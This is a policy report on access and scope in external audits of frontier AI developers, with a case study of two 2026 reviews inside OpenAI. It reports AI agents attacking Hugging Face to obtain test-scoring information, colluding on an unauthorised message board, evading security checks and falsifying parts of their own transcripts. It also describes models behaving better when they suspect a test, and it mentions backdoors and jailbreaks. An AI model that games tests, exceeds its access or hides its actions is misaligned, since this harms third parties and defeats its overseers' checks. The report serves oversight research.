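# Access and scope rules for external audits of frontier AI developers

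## What an external audit is, and the three questions that search law raises about it

An external audit of an AI developer is a check of its safety and security claims or practices by an outside body with access to non-public information. This report concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. It defines a frontier developer as one that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends the abilities of an existing one. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify.

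Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that operate them. An audit does some of both, using material that the company keeps from the public. Auditors need this material because a company may use a model only internally, or sell a less restricted version to a few customers, and tests of the public product will then miss the risk. The outside bodies call themselves auditors, evaluators or assessors more or less interchangeably, and "auditor" here covers all of them.

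### What an auditor may want to see

The list of things worth asking for is long, and different items answer different questions.

| Item | What it is | What it helps an auditor to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The answers a model gives to queries | Whether the model carries out a dangerous task on request |
| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes on the way to its answer, also called its chain of thought | Whether the model underperforms on purpose, or suspects a test |
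| Checkpoints | Saved versions of a model from different points in its training | When a behaviour first appeared |
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts and that fix how the model behaves | Abilities and faults that queries fail to bring out |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Where a fault came from |
| Monitoring records | Logs of what models did and what the company's alarms caught | Whether the safeguards work in daily use |
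| Internal messages | Staff chat and email | What people in the company knew, and when |
| Staff | Interviews with researchers, engineers and managers | How the company takes decisions in practice |

Access means what an auditor may see, query, copy or ask about. With black-box access, the narrowest form, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and activations (the values the network computes between an input and its output) and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places "grey-box" arrangements between the two. It adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

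Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries alone because a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access who suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. An auditor with access to the internals can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is better evidence than many transcripts that show no pandering. Fine-tuning allows another test. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals almost entirely, so an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can find out whether a dangerous ability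 is gone or only hidden. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box access more favorably, treating it as the minimum for an audit because queries are easy to repeat and yield concrete evidence about the system being audited. The paper also notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. An auditor who has the weights may therefore still be unable to tell where a fault came from. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators worked with black-box access only.

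### Access and scope

Scope is the set of claims, models, periods and practices that an audit sets out to cover. It is distinct from access, although both can be called broad or narrow. An auditor can have complete access and still cover less than a claim requires.

Suppose a company states that none of its models will give working help with a cyberattack. It gives an auditor full access to its flagship model, including the weights, and after three months the auditor finds the statement true of that model. The company also has an unreleased research model with fewer restrictions and a version of the flagship adapted for one large customer. The auditor doesn't know about either, and three more months with the flagship would not reveal them. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The audit's finding is correct for the flagship but misleads anyone who applies it to the whole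 company. The finding can also become outdated, for instance if the company loosens a filter in the week after the auditor leaves.

An audit can also have a wide scope while the companies control the auditor's access. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers whole companies. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information on how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies supplied that information themselves and approved which non-public parts of it METR could disclose. Readers need to know both the scope and the access to judge how much such a report proves.

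### Kinds of outside check

In a model evaluation, the auditor gives a model tasks or scenarios and analyses its responses to learn what it can do or tends to do. Auditors can have little time for this work, as in one case that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its work to fit and then received four days. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

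An audit of compliance starts instead from a document, usually the developer's published safety framework, and asks whether the company did what the document commits it to do. Decision records and interviews therefore matter more than queries to a model, and a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can pass. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes a similar practice called "confirmation", in which an outsider checks whether the company's own tests met its internal requirements and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The Forum says that its account does not cover auditing practices more broadly or regulatory compliance. OpenAI used a similar method for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outsiders reviewed the company's worst-case experiments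 rather than repeating them, because few organisations beyond the large laboratories have the infrastructure to run them. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments, which is evidence that a review of methods can be useful, though the reviewers still depended on the company's account of what it had run.

An incident investigation starts with something that went wrong and works back to the causes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The incident determines where the investigation starts, but somebody still has to decide how far back the investigators may go.

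Embedded evaluation differs from all of these in its setting. The auditor's staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, and they could do any of the work just described. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, announces a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Working on site does not determine what the auditor's staff may access. Employee-level access is the more demanding standard, and it means access comparable to that of the developer's own staff who study the same question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's six weeks on site will not meet that standard.

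### Why developers limit access, and why auditors object

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A leak would hurt the company and perhaps many other people. Training data and methods are more ordinary trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several rivals might carry them from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" for an assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

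The law also creates obstacles. Privacy law limits access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. A frank written account of a company's failings could also become evidence in court. This is a current concern for OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company over what the state calls a "loss of control" of its systems. A favourable audit, however, might help a company show that it took care. Staff privacy is another obstacle, because a company's chat system is likely to hold messages about illness, pay and quarrels alongside messages about training runs, and the people who wrote them may never have agreed to let a stranger read them.

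How much secrecy these reasons justify is open to dispute. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tests through an interface, or bring them into a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. Their proposals have gaps, some of which they acknowledge. A safe interface is hard to design because, although a small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. It is also unclear whether a company can hold visitors to its rules as firmly as its own staff. One technical arrangement that protects both the developer's model and the auditor's tests has been tried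 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. On balance, the fear of leaks supports strict conditions on deep access better than a flat refusal, at least where the auditor is willing to work on site.

Auditors and their allies object largely to the company under audit setting the limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that in OpenAI's embedded programme "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system, and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to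 speak to more people. OpenAI's point about standards is fair, but its answer leaves the decision on each request with OpenAI.

Publication is the other point of dispute. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, outside testers may publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews the research for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both aims are legitimate, but checking facts does not require the power to veto publication. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for control over what independent auditors could publish, citing trade secret protection.

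Brundage and colleagues propose a remedy from financial auditing, in which the auditor counts a refusal of access against the company unless the company adequately justifies it. This may be hard for an auditor who depends on the company to be invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

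### Consent, motive and discretion

Most audits so far have depended on the developer's consent. The company invites the auditor, they sign a contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company need not agree to another audit. Six companies signed a pledge at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor, but that pledge is also voluntary. Statutes have begun to change this. Illinois has made annual audits a legal requirement, and European Union law gives the European Commission power to evaluate models.

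An external audit, whether under a contract or a statute, resembles a search because an outsider comes in and looks through what belongs to somebody else. Courts that judge searches by the police and other officials ask about consent, motive and discretion. The question about consent is who agreed to the search, and to how much of it. The question about motive is whether the searchers' stated purpose was their real one, and whether it matters if it was not. The question about discretion is how much the rules left to the searcher's own choice.

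The comparison is loose for an invited auditor, who has no power to force entry, and closer where a statute compels the company to grant access. Even so, the three questions apply well to audits. A company can consent to an audit of one model and not of another, but it is less obvious that it can consent on behalf of the employees whose messages the auditor reads. An official who arrives to check safety procedures might really be looking for evidence for a prosecution, or for a trade secret. In a police search, the worry about discretion is mostly about the officer, but in an audit the company has discretion too, when it picks the staff whom the auditor may interview or strikes a paragraph from the report. Criteria fixed in advance and the same for every company would narrow the choices on both sides, but would not by themselves reveal why somebody wanted the audit.

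## Two proposed scales of audit access

Criteria fixed in advance need terms that everyone understands the same way. A developer and an auditor can agree on "deep access" while meaning different things by it, and readers of the finished report will seldom learn which meaning was used. Two papers from January 2026 propose standard terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer opens to an outside evaluator into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how far anyone can rely on an audit's conclusion. The scales measure different things, although their names are confusingly similar and two researchers, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, worked on both papers.

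### What the developer opens: AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues cover only audit tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They divide access into three dimensions. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. Model information is what the company discloses about its training data, the deployed product, its own tests and its safeguards. The third dimension is time. Each access level has a column below and adds to the level on its left.

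| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; a version without safety training; raw chain of thought; power to switch safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control of sampling; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
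| Training data | Topics included and excluded; areas covered by safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the company selected them |
| Deployed product | Instructions built into the product; its tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools, data connections and sampling | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
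| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and measured performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. These raw scores are called logits, and log-probabilities are the same scores converted into logarithms of probabilities. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce, and gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter that error. An evaluator who can write the loss function can train the model towards a goal they choose, for example to bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss.

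Log-probabilities are one example of what AL2 adds. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of never seeing that answer in 1,000 attempts. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is by adding up the values for its tokens, even if the model never produces it. The calculation covers only the wordings that the evaluator thinks to check, so ordinary sampling is still needed.

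AL1 includes more than the term "black-box" suggests, since evaluators get a version of the model without safety training and can turn off the filters, which ordinary customers can't do. AL1 also allows more time than some companies have given. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. The paper is not quite consistent about time, since it says evaluators at AL1 have too little to design their own tests but elsewhere treats twenty days as enough. AL3 was still largely a proposal in January 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

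The dimensions affect one another. A lot of information is of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read it. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short visit, because the evaluator needs fewer samples to reach the same precision. Other gaps are harder to fill. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find through queries even with the entire training dataset. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless allow a company to mix levels, with AL3 in one dimension and AL1 in another, and to change the mix between releases.

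### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can use the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool, and its commitments apply to the developers who sign it. The Commission also has a separate legal power to demand access to a model.

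According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is "already proven comparably safe" or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

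Accounts of the Code differ on how much access it promises these evaluators. Charnock and colleagues give the key word as "appropriate", and the Future of Life Institute as "adequate". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) quotes a commitment to "sufficient access, information, time and resources". None of these adjectives specifies which interface to build. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least twenty business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also says that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They warn that a company can follow best practice, or even the state of the art, and still fail to comply.

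The argument for AL1 as the minimum is partly an inference. The Code requires companies to give outsiders the least restricted version of a model, with its chain of thought, for monitoring after release. Giving the same access before release would be about as burdensome and risky, so Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should probably have it then too. For AL2 they rely on precedent. Companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown details of their safety filters to the British and American government testing institutes. These precedents come from different companies and years, so they show that each part of AL2 is feasible, but not that any evaluator has had all of it at once.

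A more serious problem with the mapping is that the Code may already provide for access that the scale treats as experimental. The Future of Life Institute lists activations, gradients and logits among the Code's examples of adequate access for external evaluators. Full access to these same three things distinguishes AL3, which Charnock and colleagues place beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives a similar list, but applies it to a company's in-house evaluators and adds the words "as appropriate". A reluctant company could use that qualifier to argue that its own case calls for less access. Charnock and colleagues concede that the Code is open to interpretation.

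### How far to trust the conclusion: AAL-1 to AAL-4

Brundage and colleagues' scale is most useful to the person who reads the audit. An insurer told that a company's safeguards work, for example, needs to know what the auditor checked and what the auditor took on trust. The auditor takes fewer things on trust at each successive level.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model, sees its chain of thought and logits, and can switch off its filters. The company supplies an organisation chart, interviews with key staff and written statements on matters such as training. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will not find an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment, because the auditor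 takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit.

An AAL-2 audit provides moderate assurance and takes at least months. The auditor has grey-box access to the key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and information about past incidents. The auditor also reads the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and interviews safety, security, policy and product staff. The auditor can then repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model being audited is the one the public uses. This should reveal sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying.

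At AAL-3, high assurance, auditors mostly stop relying on that assumption. Several auditors work over several years with white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, access to internal communications about safety, and authority to examine any system, process or decision. The result still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4, very high assurance, should work even if a well-funded company cheats whenever it can. It involves short-notice inspections, tamper-evident records, physical tests of hardware and several independently selected teams. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control agreements, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

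They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. One possible definition of a leading company is one that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best available at the time. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments that had not yet begun. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

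### One audit on both scales

Suppose a developer invites an auditor to test an unreleased model for 25 business days. The auditor may fine-tune the model, inspect its activations and gradients, and read the full reports of the company's own tests. The company shows the auditor no other model, offers interviews only with two managers who explain the reporting lines, and describes the training data in a single page. This audit reaches AL3 for model access and time but not for training data. On the other scale it is AAL-1, because it covers one system for five weeks and relies on the company's statements for nearly everything else. The auditor could report finding no dangerous ability in this model, but not that the company releases only models that pass such tests.

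Suppose the company withdraws access to activations and gradients but lets the auditor stay for five months. The auditor keeps access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities, interviews staff across the company, reads the records of past release decisions and incidents, samples the training logs, and checks that the deployed model matches the tested one. The audit has dropped to AL2 on one scale and risen to AAL-2 on the other. If the company advertised only its Access Level, it would appear less open than before, although its auditor could now say more about it.

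The scales overlap, but their levels do not match. A company that never gives auditors access to its models' internals cannot reach AAL-3, however long the audit lasts. AAL-1 already includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, above AL1. The Access Levels describe tests of a single model, so they leave out staff interviews and the company's other models, both of which matter a great deal to assurance.

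### The case for opening the model

Casper and colleagues (2024) pointed out that no auditor can try every input, and warned that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may misidentify what caused an answer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) took up this argument and asked how an outsider could examine a model's internals remotely without compromising the security of the model or the tests.

Another reason by 2026 was that models had become better at recognising when they were being tested (evaluation awareness), and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research reports an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons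 have different baselines, so only the change within each is informative, but both suggest that some of the good behaviour in a test may depend on the model knowing that it is being tested.

An auditor who reads the chain of thought can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes it down. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which Apollo Research cites, found stated evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while probes of the model's internal activations found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An external auditor with only the transcripts could not have run the probes or the suppression test.

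Apollo Research therefore asks for a minimum of raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also asks that outside evaluators be able to steer a model to believe that a test is real if the company does so itself. Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it would gain from wider access, which is a reason to read its list with some care. The figures are still hard to dismiss. Their main limitation is that the evidence on activations comes from Anthropic's own staff, and an outside team that knows the model less well might get less from the same tools. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which is more access than a customer gets but much less than a copy of the weights.

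Deeper access also needs time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot devise new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat failed runs. They cite the limitations METR published with its evaluation of o3. They also cite METR's later evaluation of GPT-5, for which OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. On their scale, this kind of disclosure is minimal. It gives an evaluator some reassurance about its findings but no way to check how OpenAI reached its internal results.

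### The security objections

The most detailed account of what could go wrong is a report by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier laboratories, and Google supported the project. The report pairs the kinds of access an evaluator might have with risks such as model theft, model tampering and stolen passwords, and rates most of the pairs low, medium or high.

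Permission to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone who has it could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Details of the training data could help a rival build a similar model. Plain queries carry a high risk of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and a medium risk that somebody will use the answers to train a copy. A company that already lets outsiders query its models has therefore accepted some of these risks, so it can't treat white-box access as the point where risk begins.

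In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is the case closest to what the companies fear, but Meta had distributed the model itself, whereas proposals for white-box audits generally keep the weights on the developer's machines. Most of the other incidents in the report did not involve evaluators. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are indicative. The ratings are a sensible guide to where protection is needed, but they are weak evidence of how often auditors cause leaks.

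The report proposes attaching conditions to access. Developers would keep weights in sealed hardware environments from which nothing can be exported, let evaluators fine-tune only in isolated copies, and issue credentials that expire automatically. Evaluators would undergo vetting and security training and sign agreements to destroy data and report breaches. For the field, the taskforce proposes common terms, common standards for granting and revoking access, and a way to share lessons from incidents, but not a common testing facility. Apollo Research also expects sensitive tests to take place in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to the research community. Much of the infrastructure needed to make AL3 routinely safe therefore still has to be built.

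One of these protections could weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that sessions be logged and reviewed, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in an evaluator's queries. But Brundage and colleagues recommend that the test environment prevent the company from observing or influencing the auditor's tests, so that it cannot train its next model to pass them. Both concerns are reasonable. An independent party could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, although both sides would have to trust that party.

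### Who picks the level

Named access levels make it harder for a company to overstate the access it gives. If a company announces an AL2 evaluation but withholds log-probabilities, the evaluator can point to the missing item, which it couldn't do if the company had promised only "appropriate" access. This works only if everyone defines the levels the same way. Hurel and colleagues adopted the Access Levels within four months of their publication, but put raw chain of thought and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them at AL1. A company could withhold both and still claim AL1 under Hurel and colleagues' version.

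Charnock and colleagues let the company choose which level of access to offer. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. But the company then has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation, which is supposed to help establish how dangerous the model is. A company that underestimates its model will choose shallow access, which is less likely to correct the mistake. The scale therefore mostly moves discretion from the individual items to the choice of level. That is still an improvement, because outsiders can see and criticise a choice of level more easily than a dozen small refusals in a confidential contract.

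Apollo Research suggests a rule that would go further by setting the level of access without asking the company. Under this rule, outside evaluators would receive access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used. This is close to employee-level access, and it avoids arguments about how risky the model is. The company could still get an exemption by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well, so somebody other than the company would have to judge that claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend a minimum level but do not settle which level each developer needs. Their scale also raises the question of how much discretion auditors should have, since at AAL-3 the auditor may examine anything in the company. Hurel and colleagues would have evaluators request only the access they need for their agreed scope, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to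 be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

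## Two outside reviews inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, into its offices for two reviews on agreed terms. One team investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. The other tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The reviews overlapped in time and METR had people on both, but the teams had different access and very different rights to publish.

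### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack grew out of a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, which was impossible for perhaps a third of the software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted information about how the test was scored. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, worked for METR under contract.

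The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI, reached on July 29, listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The on-site visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice, for a total of six days. Much of their evidence came from transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

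| Visit | Material from OpenAI | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with an explanation of how OpenAI had selected them | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity still missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | A nearly complete record for the agreed dates |

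After the first visit, the reviewers were still unsure how much of the attack their transcripts covered. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because collecting the rest would take much longer, and the reviewers agreed on the condition that their report describe the gaps. On the second visit they measured the gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the reviewers could find the authors of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the reviewers back and gave them a set of transcripts selected by a simple search whose logic they could check. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them.

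The third visit changed the reviewers' findings as well as their confidence in them. During that visit, they learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which their earlier search for deception had missed. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. This finding bears directly on the question of concealment, and a report written after two days, or after four, would probably have left it out.

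The original agreement did not require OpenAI to provide the fuller set. But the reviewers had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, so if OpenAI provided no more data, it faced a public report stating that the reviewers had seen less than half of the relevant activity. That may have encouraged OpenAI to share more, although Wijk and colleagues don't claim this and describe its staff as forthcoming throughout. Either way, the reviewers got nearly complete data because they could test OpenAI's first selection, which gave them grounds to ask for more.

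### What the agreed questions left out

OpenAI also chose the dates under review, June 26 to July 13. It said that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that later held the message board. The final significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The reviewers could check the end date against their transcripts and Hugging Face's account, but checking the start date was out of scope.

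The reviewers did not examine important events outside those dates. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The reviewers also could not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack other organisations. Their report is therefore good evidence of what happened to Hugging Face in one week of July, but it provides almost no evidence on whether that week was unusual.

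METR had described a much fuller investigation shortly before. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal included an analysis of root causes, covering whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. Its agreement with OpenAI was for a narrower investigation that excluded the role of training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

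These exclusions somewhat complicate the seventh question, which OpenAI added. The reviewers answered it with a qualified yes, explaining that an agent with an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat, and that this search led many agents to the message board. One researcher also told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took up one another's requests so readily. The reviewers could not investigate this because their terms allowed them to trace the misbehaviour to the design of the test but not to the training. A reader who takes the seven answers as a full explanation may therefore blame the test too much.

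Limited access also restricted what the reviewers could explain. A research model that OpenAI did not intend for release accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the reviewers could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could give the model a slightly different task to see whether it behaved the same way. The reviewers also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems. They had to request each dataset, and they relied on conversations with nine researchers to understand how OpenAI had assembled the datasets.

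### Six days, a thousand transcripts and free credits

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the reviewers sometimes noticed late, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

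The reviewers left some of the analysis unread. On their last visit, they ran a new search of the full set for agents that had evaded security checks, but they didn't have time to work most of the results into the report. Its examples come from the earlier, smaller set instead. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, calls the result "not exactly a complete study" and quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the analysis agents were often wrong or overconfident. The reviewers list the same faults themselves, and add that the work would have been infeasible in the time they had without AI help. More days on site would have allowed more checking by hand, but there was probably too much material for people to read in full.

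METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for running its models, and estimates that the investigation used roughly $400,000 worth. The credits paid for the analysis and did not add to METR's income, so they are a weaker reason for doubt than a fee would be. But the reviewers still depended on OpenAI, which decided how fast they could run its models and by the third visit had raised the limit to ten times the original. OpenAI also switched off filters that had at first blocked their work on hacking material. A less helpful company could have left both restrictions in place and still claimed to have given the reviewers every transcript they asked for.

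### Redactions and future invitations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general description of scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

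This arrangement is better for readers than silent editing, because they can see where most of the important gaps are and have an assurance about the others from someone who read the original. But they still don't get the missing facts. For example, how OpenAI trained the main model is closely related to why the agents misbehaved, and readers know only that some information about the training was left out.

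Beyond its redactions, OpenAI also commented on the drafts. In response, the reviewers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

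Few auditors admit this so openly. The concern is reasonable, because the public would know less if a harsh report led companies to stop letting outsiders investigate incidents. But from the footnote, readers can tell only which way the report may lean, not how far. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former United States science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The report's measurements deserve the most confidence, especially those on missing data, since OpenAI repeated that analysis and got a result that reflected poorly on its own first selection. The descriptions of OpenAI as forthcoming and of the exercise as an excellent precedent deserve less, because a wish to be invited back would show most easily in praise.

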